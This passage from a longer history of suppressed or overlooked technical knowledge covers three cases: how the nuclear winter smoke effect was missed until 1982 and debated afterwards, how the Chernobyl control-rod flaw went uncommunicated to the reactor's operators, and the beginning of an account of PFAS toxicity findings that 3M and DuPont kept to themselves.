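The proviso about protection matters a great deal because many companies had not installed any. George Baker, a retired professor who campaigns for a more resilient grid, blamed this on the lack of rules for civilian infrastructure. Companies feared that early investments might not meet later standards, and power stations had no assured way to recover the cost. William Graham, who had chaired the EMP Commission, warned in 2017 that even a small weapon could endanger unprotected systems. Both men made these arguments before EPRI published its study, so they were not replying to it. Each side has an interest in the answer, since EPRI works for the companies that would pay for protection, and Graham had worked on EMP since the 1960s. Nobody can settle the matter with a new full-scale test, because the 1963 treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space.

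On January 11, 2021, Energy Secretary Dan Brouillette issued unclassified waveforms for the whole pulse. *Physical Characteristics of HEMP Waveform Benchmarks* (Brouillette, 2021) notes that the United States had never before set any for assessing the power grid and other civilian infrastructure. The curve for the fast pulse came from an international standard published in the 1990s, which utilities could have used since then. Military secrecy therefore explains little of the industry's inaction on the fast pulse. The lack of an official American figure may explain more, if companies were waiting to learn what regulators would accept. For the slow pulse, Brouillette revised part of the older international curve and cited the commission's 2017 work.

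Brouillette did not require companies to protect anything and called the memo "the first step in a long conversation" with civilian users. He recommended that they test their equipment with increasingly strong pulses until it failed, safeguard the results, and share them with government agencies. Safeguarding the results is sensible because a list of weak points would help an attacker, but it may also prevent independent researchers from seeing the measurements they would need to check EPRI's conclusions.

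## Nuclear winter: why smoke was overlooked for nearly four decades

Power companies waited decades for figures on electromagnetic pulse that the military already had, but the military seems to have had no figures on nuclear winter, the prolonged global cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause after a nuclear war. Two atmospheric chemists pointed out the danger of smoke in a 1982 article in an environmental journal, 37 years after Hiroshima burned. The Livermore weapons laboratory began its own study because of their article.

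### How smoke could cool the Earth

A nuclear fireball gives off a pulse of heat that can ignite materials kilometers away. The blast wave that follows blows out some of the flames but starts other fires in wrecked buildings. Where fuel is dense and the wind is light, the fires may merge into a firestorm, a single mass fire whose rising hot air draws in wind from all sides. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a review from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, traces the steps that would lead from a firestorm to a colder climate.

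Burning wood, asphalt, oil and plastics give off smoke that contains soot, a black form of carbon that strongly absorbs sunlight. Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but smoke that reaches the stratosphere can stay for years because it is above the rain. A firestorm may carry some smoke that high directly. Smoke that stops lower down can also climb, because sunlight warms the soot, which heats the surrounding air and rises with it.

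Soot high in the atmosphere blocks much of the sunlight but lets infrared heat from the ground escape to space. Land cools within days and the oceans much more slowly. Less rain falls, partly because the warm layer of smoke overhead suppresses the rising air that forms rain clouds. Crops then fail for lack of warmth, light and water, even in countries that took no part in the war.

Dust from the explosions would block much less sunlight than smoke, which helps explain why early studies were reassuring. *LLNL Study of the Global-Scale Physical Effects of a Nuclear Exchange* (Tarter, MacCracken and colleagues, 1983) calculated both effects for a large war. A few weeks afterwards, dust in the stratosphere would cut direct sunlight by about 60 percent but total sunlight by only 15 percent, because dust mostly scatters light and much of the scattered light still reaches the ground. After a month,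 smoke would cut sunlight at the ground across the middle latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere by about 80 percent, or by 95 percent if rain was slow to remove it.

### Dust and ozone, 1952 to 1975

The first studies compared bombs with volcanoes because great eruptions had dimmed the sun for years. Norair Lulejian, the Air Force officer who later criticized the Bravo fallout forecast, asked whether very large bombs could throw up enough dust to do the same. His internal study, *Effects of Superweapons Upon the Climate of the World* (Lulejian, 1952), drew on secret test data but did not consider smoke. He concluded that the dust might dim the sun if one such bomb exploded every few years, but warned that his estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

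In 1956 a US Weather Bureau study found it conceivable that dust from a nuclear war could start a new ice age. The government did not publicize the study, according to *Wintry Doom* (2022), Spencer Weart's history for the American Institute of Physics. Two years later the climatologist Helmut Landsberg wrote in a published review that such dust could alter the climate for a few years, but hardly anyone noticed. So a milder version of the 1956 warning was soon public, and both versions concerned dust.

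Research institutes took up the subject in the 1960s. Robert Ayres of the Hudson Institute wrote three volumes in 1965 on the environmental effects of nuclear weapons, covering blast, fire and fallout. E. S. Batten of RAND studied how dust affects climate in 1966. Neither work appears to have been secret, and the National Academies list both as ordinary references. Barry Commoner, a biologist who wrote for the general public, cited a related Hudson Institute report in a 1966 book. Although Ayres considered fire, no assessment before 1982 included the effects of the smoke, according to the Academies.

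Smoke may not have been entirely overlooked. According to Weart's notes, the biologists Paul and Anne Ehrlich speculated about smoke as well as dust in a 1970 book, twelve years before the discovery, but apparently nobody had calculated how much light the smoke would block.

The ozone work of 1973 and 1974 was also public. It grew out of a dispute over supersonic airliners, whose exhaust contains the same nitrogen oxides that a fireball produces. Martin (1988), in *Nuclear winter*, a study of the politics of the debate, notes the irony that scientists first examined how past nuclear tests had affected ozone to show that the aircraft would do little harm, and others then realized that a full-scale war would be far worse than the tests. After Foley and Ruderman's 1973 paper, John Hampson suggested in *Nature* in 1974 that such a war could destroy nearly all the ozone and expose the Earth to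 strong ultraviolet light for a year or more, but neither paper was about smoke.

In its 1975 assessment, the National Academy of Sciences predicted the loss of about half the world's ozone. It judged that dust from 10,000 megatons of explosions would probably cool the Earth no more than the eruption of Krakatau did in 1883, but conceded that it could not rule out more dramatic changes. Tarter and colleagues later wrote that the study had neglected any effects of fires beyond their immediate surroundings. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War* (1975), a booklet for the public, has chapters on fallout, high-altitude dust and ozone but none on smoke. Some critics did object that firestorms might pollute the air badly enough to "force Homo sapiens into extinction", but again without a calculation.

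### How open science found the effect

In 1980 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences began a study for its journal *Ambio* on the consequences of nuclear war. The editors asked Paul Crutzen, a Dutch chemist working in West Germany, to write about the atmosphere. His doctoral research had shown how nitrogen oxides regulate ozone, and he had recently collected smoke from burning forests in Brazil.

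Crutzen and his co-author, John Birks, first modeled ozone and found no significant loss, because the superpowers had been replacing multi-megaton bombs with larger numbers of smaller warheads, whose clouds carry less nitrogen oxide into the high stratosphere. At about the same time, the journalist Jonathan Schell was arguing in the *New Yorker* that a nuclear war could end human life, mainly by destroying the ozone layer. In 1983 Tarter and colleagues still predicted an average ozone loss of 30 to 35 percent over the Northern Hemisphere, probably because their scenario included 4,700 megatons in warheads of half a megaton or more.

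While working on the article, Crutzen and Birks happened to think about smoke. A quick calculation showed that it could absorb much of the sunlight, and they called the result "twilight at noon". They did not estimate how far temperatures would fall. They circulated a draft in early 1982 and published it that June.

Other scientists came to the same problem by studying the extinction of the dinosaurs. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and two colleagues proposed that an asteroid had thrown up enough dust to darken the Earth and kill most plants. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist, had already told Luis Alvarez at a lecture in 1979 that such a cloud would also cool the land sharply. In March 1981 William Moran of the National Research Council, the Academies' research arm, saw a parallel with the dust from nuclear explosions and set up a panel to discuss it.

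Richard Turco, who worked for the defense research company R&D Associates, was modeling the asteroid's dust with colleagues including Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman and James Pollack. Pollack and Toon had come to the subject partly by studying Mars, which a giant dust storm had cooled, and had worked with the astronomer Carl Sagan on volcanic haze. When the panel met in April 1982, Turco presented estimates for nuclear dust, and he and Eric Jones described Crutzen and Birks's findings on smoke. According to the National Academies, the panel immediately recognized that the smoke findings were important.

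Turco, Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan published their own results in *Science* in December 1983. *Nuclear winter* (Turco, 1983) adapted methods that the scientists had used to study volcanic eruptions. In its main scenario, a war of 5,000 megatons, the temperature over land would be around −20°C after about a month. Temperatures would stay below normal for about 300 days. The paper also described a 100-megaton attack on cities that would have severe effects. Martin points out that this meant 1,000 bombs and the burning of a vast number of cities, although readers often took it to mean 100 bombs. He argues that a more realistic 100-megaton war would burn relatively few cities and probably cause little cooling.

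The model was one-dimensional. It calculated how light and heat moved up and down through a single column of air, so it could not show winds carrying warmth from the oceans to the land. The scientists acknowledged in the text that the oceans would soften the cooling, but their abstract and tables emphasized the extreme results for land. They openly wanted to promote arms control, and Sagan had already described the findings in *Parade*, a newspaper supplement with a circulation of 30 million. Such wide publicity ensured that people would not overlook smoke again, but it also gave critics a reason to suspect the science.

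### What Livermore knew

Tarter and colleagues finished their study at Livermore on August 15, 1983, four months before the *Science* paper. They assumed a war of 5,300 megatons that would put 208 million metric tons of smoke into the air, about 150 million of it from cities. Their opening summary projected that continental land would cool by up to 30°C. In their own two-dimensional climate model, which allowed for differences in latitude, land in the Northern Hemisphere cooled by an average of 5 to 10°C, and they thought the middle of a continent might cool several times as much. The detailed climate section attributes the 30°C figure to calculations by Turco's group, whose draft they had read, so the projection in the summary was partly another group's result.

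They warned that their estimate of the amount of smoke could be wrong by a factor of more than ten. They also assumed that smoke would travel and wash out as it does in a normal atmosphere, an assumption they called "clearly not valid" but could not yet correct.

This was an internal report, and its cover forbade outside distribution. The Energy Department released it only recently, after a Freedom of Information Act request. But it was unclassified, and within days one of its leaders presented preliminary estimates of the climatic effects at a conference in Sicily that August (MacCracken, 1983, *Nuclear War*). The restriction therefore did little to delay recognition of the danger, but it kept a useful fact out of the public debate. The critics included prominent scientists at Livermore, and for four decades few people knew that the laboratory's own study had broadly agreed with Turco's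 group.

Tarter and colleagues wrote that Crutzen and Birks were "the first to recognize" the role that smoke might play. Edward Teller, who founded the Livermore laboratory and had studied nuclear weapons since 1942, had never thought of it, according to Portside's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024), a reprint of a National Security Archive article. He looked for ways to weaken the theory but conceded in *Nature* that "the possibility of nuclear winter has not been excluded". Teller recalled that Livermore had studied the climatic effects of dust in the 1960s, and he would probably have heard if its scientists had also known about smoke.

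### Secrecy or habit

Secrecy hampered the government's own studies of nuclear war. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Studies of Consequences of Nuclear War* (1961), an internal staff paper, describes how the Commission answered White House requests. Managers borrowed one or two scientists for a month or two, told them not to discuss the project with other staff, and stopped the work when the deadline passed. The short deadlines and security rules kept out colleagues "whose assistance would have been valuable".

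The results were correspondingly limited. In July 1958 commissioner Willard Libby told President Eisenhower that a war of 15,000 megatons would have only minor effects on the weather. A White House official had asked Libby to speak for five or ten minutes and avoid all detail. According to the 1961 paper, nobody ever documented the basis for Libby's judgments. The paper also lists factors that earlier studies had left out, including the indirect effects of fallout and fire on forests, wildlife and "local and global weather". The staff wanted four or five more scientists to work on such questions permanently. They found only one existing employee to assign full time, Harold Knapp, but he went on to estimate the doses from milk in Utah instead.

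This seems to be the closest anyone in the government came to the subject before 1982. The list does not mention smoke, however, and in these studies the Commission usually estimated cancers and genetic damage from radiation. If its scientists had been free to talk to each other, one of them might have asked what fires would do to the weather, but scientists assigned to study radiation had little reason to study burning cities, whether or not they could discuss it.

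The military had more reason to study fire but did not. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), Lynn Eden of Stanford University asks why American war plans counted blast damage but omitted fire damage, although fire had burned down Hiroshima. She argues that military organizations had settled on one way of defining the problem, which she calls an organizational frame. Eden (2006) explains in *Response to My Critics* that an organization's history and goals determine which specialists it recruits, and that those specialists then turn their knowledge into routines. The Air Force wanted to destroy particular targets, and it relied on engineers who knew how blast damages structures. Fire seemed too dependent on weather and other local conditions to predict, so planners left it out of their routine calculations.

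Eden describes a briefing on the nuclear war plan at which someone asked, "How many people do you kill?" The briefing officer replied that the subject was "counter-military operations" and continued. Eden interprets the question as breaking the unspoken rules of the briefing, which covered physical damage to military targets.

In the 1980s Harold Brode, a physicist working on government contracts, developed a method of predicting fire damage. He and another physicist, Theodore Postol, convinced Eden that fire from large weapons near cities would usually destroy a wider area than blast, and that planners could predict fire damage about as well as blast damage. Other specialists disputed this. In 1992 the Pentagon decided not to reconsider fire in its war plan. Nuclear winter had made headlines around the world nearly ten years earlier, so ignorance could not have been the reason.

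Historians have suggested that planners avoided the subject of fire because it was too horrible, or because they feared the public's reaction. Eden found little support for either idea. The planners showed no special sensitivity about fire and "no fears that the details of their calculations would reach the public". She allows that research on senior Air Force officers might reveal more unease than she found lower down. But people who trust the classification system have little reason to fear exposure, a point she does not discuss in this passage, so the planners' calm does not show that secrecy was unimportant. Secrecy may have protected the neglect of fire from outside criticism even if it did not cause it.

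Eden was studying damage to targets, so applying her explanation to the climate takes a further step. Estimating the smoke from a nuclear war requires first estimating how much would burn, so planners who never made that estimate were unlikely to ask where the smoke would go. Martin adds that military scientists were mainly interested in immediate effects, which matter for fighting and deterring a war.

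None of this explains why civilian scientists also overlooked the smoke in 1975, when they were free to publish and had no war plan to write. They missed it partly because the science was immature, and measurements of soot and similar particles improved greatly in the following years. But Weart notes that people had known for decades that smoke from forest fires could dim the sun thousands of miles away. Crutzen's rough calculation required no secret data, but it did require an understanding of both smoke and the upper atmosphere, which few people had. A physicist could probably have made a similar estimate in the 1960s, when Ayres was already writing about fires.

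A secret study of smoke may still turn up. Lawrence Badash's *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (2009) and a 2011 article by Matthias Dörries both cover the classified research of the 1950s and 1960s. Weart relies on them when he writes that secret studies suggested serious effects on the atmosphere, but he reports no early secret finding about smoke. Scouras and colleagues know of no important classified study of nuclear winter, though they did not search for one.

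### Lower estimates and later models

Critics of the 1983 paper concentrated on its simple model and its assumptions about how much would burn. *Recent Assessments of the Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War* (Turco, 1986) reviews the next few years of research. R. D. Small and B. W. Bush calculated that attacks on targets outside cities would burn only a tenth to a hundredth of the fuel that earlier studies had assumed. A later analysis raised their figures about tenfold. The dispute was of limited importance because most of the soot would come from cities and industry. Turco also pointed out that about 400 million tons of plastics, which burn with a black, sooty smoke, were in use in the industrial countries.

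Three-dimensional models could represent winds and the warmth of the oceans. In 1986 Schneider and Starley Thompson concluded from these models that "nuclear autumn" was a better name for the likely result. They did not mean that the danger was small, since a sharp cold spell in the growing season can ruin a harvest. Turco maintained that the new results were close to the original ones when properly compared, and cited models in which summer temperatures over land fell by up to 35°C within a week. He was defending his own theory, but studies from the early 1990s also found average cooling over land of 10 to 20°C.

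The Defense Department had asked the National Academies for an assessment in early 1983, before the *Science* paper appeared, and the National Research Council published it as *The Effects on the Atmosphere of a Major Nuclear Exchange* (1985). According to Turco, this report and two others, by the Royal Society of Canada and an international scientific committee, found nuclear winter a clear possibility but stressed the uncertainties. In a report to Congress, the Defense Department accepted that smoke and dust could block sunlight but argued that this only strengthened the case for its existing policy of deterrence. President Reagan called nuclear winter "theoretically possible", according to the National Security Archive.

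Much of the argument was about the burden of proof. Martin observes that proponents tried to show that the worst could happen, while critics demanded evidence that it probably would. The critics mostly criticized existing models rather than building their own. Badash describes a similar disagreement in 1939, when Enrico Fermi thought it conservative to play down the possibility of a chain reaction and Leo Szilard thought it conservative to assume one would happen and take precautions.

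Research almost stopped after the Cold War ended. It resumed in 2007, when Toon, Alan Robock and others modeled a war between India and Pakistan with a total yield of little more than one megaton. They found that the smoke would cool the Earth by an average of 1.25°C for years and reduce rainfall by about 10 percent. For 150 million tons of smoke, about the amount they expected from a large war between the United States and Russia, they calculated a global average cooling of 7 to 8°C. Some cooling remained after a decade. The −20°C from 1983 is not comparable with these figures because it was a temperature over land. In 2019 the same group got consistent results from a newer climate model, but in both studies they assumed the amount of smoke instead of calculating it from fires.

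Two weapons laboratories then tested the regional case by simulating the fires themselves. All these studies started from the same war between India and Pakistan:

| Study | Main result |
|---|---|
| Michael Mills and colleagues, 2014 | Global cooling of 1.1°C in the first year, reaching 1.6°C after about five years |
| Jon Reisner and colleagues, Los Alamos, 2018 | Modest effects in the first few years and no nuclear winter |
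| Benjamin Wagman and colleagues, Livermore, 2020 | More cooling than Reisner found, but shorter-lived than in Mills's results |

Reisner used the same climate model as Mills, but their results differed because they had different estimates of how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. That amount depends on how much fuel the city contains and whether a firestorm forms. Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen objected in 2019 that the fire in Reisner's simulation was "not typical" of those that would follow an attack on densely populated cities. Neither side can settle this by experiment, and the best historical evidence comes from cities that burned in the 1940s, whose buildings and contents were different from those of modern cities.

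### The 2025 report

Congress ordered a new assessment in its defense act for 2021, and a National Academies committee completed it as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, published in June 2025. The committee proposed four scenarios for future research, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 nuclear explosions. It criticized earlier studies for assuming that wars would be far larger than present arsenals would allow and that countries would use all their weapons, when about half was more likely. The committee did no modeling of its own and did not estimate how much any of the four scenarios would cool the Earth. Radioactive fallout was outside its remit.

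The committee found the uncertainties especially large in the early steps, such as what would burn and how much soot it would produce, and in the last steps, which depend on how people would respond. It recommended that several groups run their models on the same inputs and compare the results, as climate scientists routinely do. It also found that researchers knew little about how plants and animals would cope with sudden cooling, because most studies of climate change concern gradual warming.

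In the first phase of its work, the committee used classified information to evaluate computer models of the particles that explosions and fires would release. Scientists disagree most about this part of the problem, and outsiders cannot examine all the evidence. Secrecy may therefore be a greater obstacle to research on nuclear winter now than it was in 1982, when the main difficulty was that nobody had asked about the smoke.

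At the report's public launch, the committee's members urged researchers to look beyond extreme cases to the "realm of possible outcomes", according to the Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. Eleven days earlier, Robock (2025), in *Earth in Flames*, written with Toon, had restated the case that nuclear arsenals threaten humanity with famine. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, called the report comprehensive but cautious, and noted that it largely avoided judging which studies were more credible.

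Ross, a historian, argues that the dispute follows institutional interests. University scientists tend to predict severe cooling, which would make a nuclear first strike suicidal even if the enemy never retaliated. Scientists at the weapons laboratories tend to doubt it, and their employers benefit from spending on nuclear weapons. He complains that the laboratories do not work with university researchers, who learn about the laboratories' studies from conference talks and published papers. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the laboratories, also paid for the 2025 report. But scientists' views follow their institutions less closely than Ross suggests. Livermore's scientists largely agreed with Turco's group in 1983, and Wagman's results fall between those of Los Alamos and the universities. Several of the university scientists have also campaigned for disarmament,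 so both sides have an interest in the answer.

Scientists on both sides largely agree that a large quantity of soot in the stratosphere would cool the whole Earth substantially, but they disagree about whether fires from a nuclear war would put that much there. For a war between India and Pakistan, published estimates range from almost no lasting effect to a drop in global temperature of more than 1.5°C, enough to damage harvests in many countries. For a war between the United States and Russia, the most severe forecasts come mainly from one group of researchers and their collaborators, and neither weapons laboratory has published a comparable recent study.

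In December 2024 the United Nations General Assembly voted to set up a scientific panel to study the effects of nuclear war, which the UN had last studied in 1988. China was the only nuclear-armed country to vote in favor, and the United States abstained. The panel is expected to publish its findings in 2027.

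## Chernobyl: a known reactor flaw that the operators were not told about

In late 1983, Soviet physicists found that the emergency shutdown system in the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, in Ukraine, could briefly increase the reactor's power instead of reducing it. The institutes responsible for the design wrote letters about the problem and proposed remedies. On April 26, 1986, an operator of Chernobyl's Unit 4, who apparently knew nothing about the flaw, pressed the shutdown button, and the reactor exploded within seconds. The accident killed 31 plant workers and rescuers in the first months, and 135,000 people had to leave their homes.

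The fullest account of who knew about the flaw is the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) wrote it for the agency's head. It reprints a 1991 report by a commission that Nikolai Shteynberg chaired for the Soviet nuclear regulator, and INSAG relied on that commission for much of its account of what happened before the accident.

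### How a shutdown could raise the power

The RBMK, the type of reactor at Chernobyl, had a graphite core 7 meters high and almost 12 meters across, with about 1,660 vertical channels of uranium fuel. The graphite slowed the neutrons to sustain the chain reaction. Water flowing through the channels carried away heat and absorbed some of the neutrons. Steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so when more of the water boiled, the chain reaction sped up and boiled still more. At high power, the heating of the fuel slowed the reaction enough to compensate, but below about a fifth of full power it did not, so any rise in power tended to cause a further rise.

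Operators controlled the reaction with 211 rods of neutron-absorbing material, most of which entered the core from above through water-filled channels. The designers had attached a length of graphite below most of the absorbers to keep water out of the space a withdrawn rod left. When an operator pulled a rod all the way up, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 meters of water beneath it. In an emergency shutdown, the rod came down and the graphite pushed out this water before the absorber arrived. Because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up. The rods took 18 seconds to insert fully.

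The danger depended on how many control rods were already partly inserted. Engineers expressed this as a margin, the equivalent number of fully effective rods in the core. Calculations after the accident showed that the shutdown system strongly suppressed the reaction with a margin of about 30 rods, but sped it up for the first eight seconds with a margin of 7.

The operating rules required a shutdown if the margin fell to 15. But the operators thought its purpose was to help them keep the power even across the large core. The control room had no convenient display of the margin, and a computer 50 meters from the control desk took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it.

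### The Leningrad accident of 1975

On November 30, 1975, an accident at the first large RBMK, near Leningrad, destroyed a fuel channel and released radioactivity. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in the channel. The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which was responsible for the reactor's design and ran the Soviet nuclear weapons program, set up a commission to reconsider the reactor's safety. In May 1976 the commission's members recommended further study of what would happen if water in the core suddenly turned to steam. The Kurchatov Institute, which supervised the scientific side of the design, wanted an additional, faster shutdown system.

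Shteynberg's commission inferred from these recommendations that the ministry's experts knew the design was at fault, although the Leningrad operators had also let the margin fall well below 15 rods. It found that the people in charge of running RBMK plants never learned the real causes, and INSAG found that the Chernobyl operators had not either.

The Leningrad accident showed that the reactor could become unstable and that its shutdown system was too slow. It is less clear whether anyone realized then that the rods could raise the power. In February 1977 the chief designer proposed sending short rods up from the bottom of the core during an emergency shutdown, and Shteynberg's commission says this was meant to offset the rods' effect. But the commission also says that physicists discovered the effect by experiment in 1983. The designers may have suspected it six years earlier, or the commission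 may have read a later concern into the 1977 proposal. Most plants, including Chernobyl's Unit 4, never adopted the proposal.

### The warnings of 1983 and 1984

In November and December 1983, physicists were starting up two new reactors: Unit 1 at Ignalina in Lithuania and Unit 4 at Chernobyl, the reactor that later exploded. INSAG's own chapters mention the discovery only at Ignalina, but Shteynberg's commission states that tests at both reactors revealed the effect.

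On December 23 the Kurchatov Institute warned in a letter that an emergency shutdown at reduced power could speed up the reaction, and that more thorough analysis would probably "reveal other dangerous situations". Its scientists wanted the designers to eliminate the water beneath the rods and to analyze shutdowns under realistic conditions. In the meantime, they wanted to limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely.

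On February 2, 1984, the institute that had designed the reactor informed the other organizations and every RBMK plant that it intended to let operators withdraw no more than 150 control rods completely. The rest would have to stay at least half a meter inside the core. But the designers did not change the rods, and nobody added the limit to the operating procedures. According to INSAG, many people apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur, and the matter "was forgotten". The proposed limit was also weak, since it would have permitted a margin of only 3 to 5 rods.

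Someone at Chernobyl therefore presumably received a letter about the problem two years before the accident. Yet Shteynberg's commission found that RBMK operators had "no idea" that the margin determined whether the shutdown system would work. Perhaps the plant's offices never passed the letter on to the operators, or perhaps it announced a coming restriction without clearly explaining the danger.

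### The night of the test

On the night of April 25, 1986, the operators of Unit 4 were preparing to test whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the cooling pumps until the emergency generators started. While they were switching between control systems, the reactor's heat output fell from about 500 megawatts to 30, compared with 3,200 at full power. Xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons, was building up in the core, so they had to withdraw most of the control rods to bring the output back to 200 megawatts, still below the minimum of 700 in the test plan. The equivalent of about eight control rods remained in the core, according to later calculations.

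The test began at 1:23:04 a.m., and for about half a minute the instruments showed nothing that required action. At 1:23:40 the senior reactor engineer pressed the emergency shutdown button, though nobody has established why. Three seconds later, alarms indicated that the power was too high and rising too fast. Fuel broke apart and fuel channels burst. The pressure lifted the reactor's cover and jammed the control rods partway down.

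The rods may not have started the surge. An article in Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, describes a rival view that the surge started because the slowing pumps allowed enough water to boil at the bottom of the core. Soviet scientists built three computer models of the accident, and all three showed the power shifting to the bottom of the core as the rods came down. But the predicted surge ranged from 3.5 to about 80 times the initial power, and none reproduced the alarms at three seconds.

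INSAG concluded in INSAG-7 that the rods were "probably a decisive contributory factor". A second Soviet working group also named the rods and the effect of steam as the main factors. Its members included the then directors of the Kurchatov Institute and the design institute, who had good reason to prefer another explanation.

### How the explanation changed

Some Soviet scientists blamed the reactor's design within days. On May 1, V. P. Volkov, who led the Kurchatov Institute's research on RBMK safety, wrote to its director, Anatoly Aleksandrov, that the design of the core, not the operators' actions, had caused the accident. He wrote to the country's leaders on May 9. By the end of the month, experts at the Ministry of Power, which ran the plant, had also identified the control rods as a cause. But in June Aleksandrov, in effect judging his own institute's work, chaired a scientific council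 that attributed the accident entirely to the operators' errors.

The Soviet delegation presented this version to more than 500 experts in Vienna that August. Its report, *The Accident at the Chernobyl AES and Its Consequences* (State Committee for Using the Atomic Energy of USSR, 1986), was marked "not for publication". The delegation mainly blamed "an extremely improbable combination" of rule violations by the staff.

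INSAG then had a week to write the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1. Its members relied on the Soviet documents and on conversations with Soviet experts, whose presentation they called "frank and open". They discussed the reactor's dangerous response to steam and warned that some details would probably prove wrong, but they concluded that "errors and violations of procedures were the major factors". They wrote that the shutdown came too late and the rods moved too slowly, but did not write that the rods could have raised the power. A speaker in Vienna mentioned the remedy for this flaw, a new rule keeping every rod at least 1.2 meters inside the core, but the foreign experts did not learn of the flaw itself.

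Some Western analysts used the Soviet data to model the accident, found that steam alone could hardly explain such a rapid surge, and proposed the control rods as another cause. Soviet experts first acknowledged the rods' effect at another conference in Vienna in the autumn of 1987, nearly four years after the tests at Ignalina.

In 1992 INSAG withdrew or changed several of its earlier criticisms of the operators:

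| Subject | 1986 report | 1992 report |
|---|---|---|
| Running below 700 megawatts | Safety procedures forbade it | No rule forbade it, though one should have |
| Low margin of rods | The operator had a printout showing it and continued | The operator probably did not know the figure |
| Disabling the automatic shutdown linked to the turbines | That shutdown would have saved the reactor | Procedures required disabling it at low power, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
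| Disconnecting the emergency cooling | A violation of safety principles | The chief engineer had authorized it, and it did not affect the accident |

The supposed ban on running below 700 megawatts came from oral statements by Soviet experts to INSAG in the week after the Vienna meeting. INSAG still held the operators responsible for letting the margin fall too low and for changing the test plan on the spot, which it called reprehensible. It used the same word for the failure to correct a flaw that engineers had known about for years.

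### Secrecy and the rival explanations

The operators did break an important rule on the morning of April 25, when the margin fell to about 13 rods and they kept the reactor running for hours instead of shutting it down. Shteynberg's commission assumed they did this deliberately, although the operators also had reason to distrust the computer's figure. Like the workers at Oak Ridge, they had not been told what made the situation dangerous.

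Operators could also reach the dangerous state while following the rules. The commission described a reactor running normally at full power with a margin of 26 rods. If an automatic system cut its power sharply, the margin could fall below 15 within about an hour. The rules then required a shutdown, which could have caused the same explosion.

Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who oversaw the test, went to prison for his part in the accident. In a 1995 article in Nuclear Engineering International, he argued that nobody should run a reactor that can explode under conditions its operators cannot avoid. The commission's example supports his argument, although he was defending himself.

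Cost helps to explain the design. The reactor responded strongly to steam partly because the designers wanted to get more energy from each load of fuel. They made the shutdown system reduce power gradually in most emergencies because suddenly losing a large plant would disrupt the electricity grid. Replacing the rods in every RBMK would also have been expensive. But a warning in the operating manual would have cost almost nothing, so cost does not explain why the operators never received one.

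Bureaucracy also explains part of the silence. One ministry was responsible for the reactor's design, and another ran the plants. Until 1984, the nuclear safety regulator belonged to the first ministry. Plant managers needed the designers' consent for important changes, but the designers were not responsible for running the plants.

The designers may also have misjudged the danger. The computer models needed to calculate it became available only shortly before the accident. Shteynberg's commission wrote in one place that the designers had realized the full danger, but in others that they had failed to work out the consequences. The second account fits better with how readily they stopped pursuing the problem.

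The design institute wrote to every plant about the 1983 discovery, so there is little sign that formal secrecy kept it from the operators. The evidence of secrecy is stronger for the Leningrad accident, when officials gave a doubtful explanation and the people running similar reactors never heard the real one. If the operators had known about that accident, they might have treated the 1984 letter as a second warning and asked what had happened to the promised limit.

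Secrecy also made it less likely that anyone outside the responsible institutes would find the flaw. INSAG thought that an independent review would "surely" have exposed the design's deficiencies. The Western analysts' quick success after Vienna supports this, although they were trying to explain a famous disaster. Before 1986, few details of the RBMK had been published, and foreign engineers had much less reason to study it.

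Soviet officials later told INSAG that they had replaced the rods with a design that left no water beneath them and had shortened the insertion time to 12 seconds. They had also equipped every RBMK with an additional shutdown system that worked in less than 2.5 seconds. Engineers tested that system in 1987 and 1988, more than a decade after the Kurchatov Institute had asked for one.

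## PFAS chemicals: toxicity findings kept inside 3M and DuPont

3M and DuPont, two private American companies, kept to themselves information about their own products, a family of chemicals called PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances). In November 1975 3M's chemists matched a substance in the general public's blood to a chemical that 3M made. In 1981 DuPont found that a related chemical passes from pregnant women to their babies. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) learned in 1998 that 3M's chemicals were in the public's blood. It learned of DuPont's finding in 2001, when a lawyer with a case against DuPont sent it the company's documents.

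### Why the chemicals last

A PFAS molecule contains a chain of carbon atoms with fluorine attached where similar chemicals have hydrogen. The carbon-fluorine bond is one of the strongest in chemistry, so the molecule withstands heat, repels oil and water, and resists the natural processes that break down most other compounds in soil, water and the body. *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time* (Grandjean, 2026) reports that retired 3M workers took about three years to lose half the PFOA in their blood and about five years to lose half the PFOS. Anyone who keeps drinking contaminated water therefore accumulates these chemicals, and a mother passes some of them to her child through the placenta and her milk.

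This history centers on two PFAS compounds, PFOS and PFOA. 3M began producing PFAS commercially in the early 1950s and used PFOS chemistry in Scotchgard stain repellent, firefighting foam and coatings for paper packaging. DuPont bought PFOA, which it called C8, and used it from 1951 to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia.

### The calls about blood

3M was studying the toxicity of PFAS in mice by 1950. *The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) describes a 1961 report by Dorothy Hood, DuPont's chief of toxicology, who found that materials used to make Teflon enlarged the livers of rats even at low doses. She advised workers to handle the materials "with extreme care". Such results were not alarming in themselves, since many useful chemicals are toxic to people who handle them in bulk. They became more serious when outside scientists found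 what seemed to be the same chemicals in people who had never worked with them.

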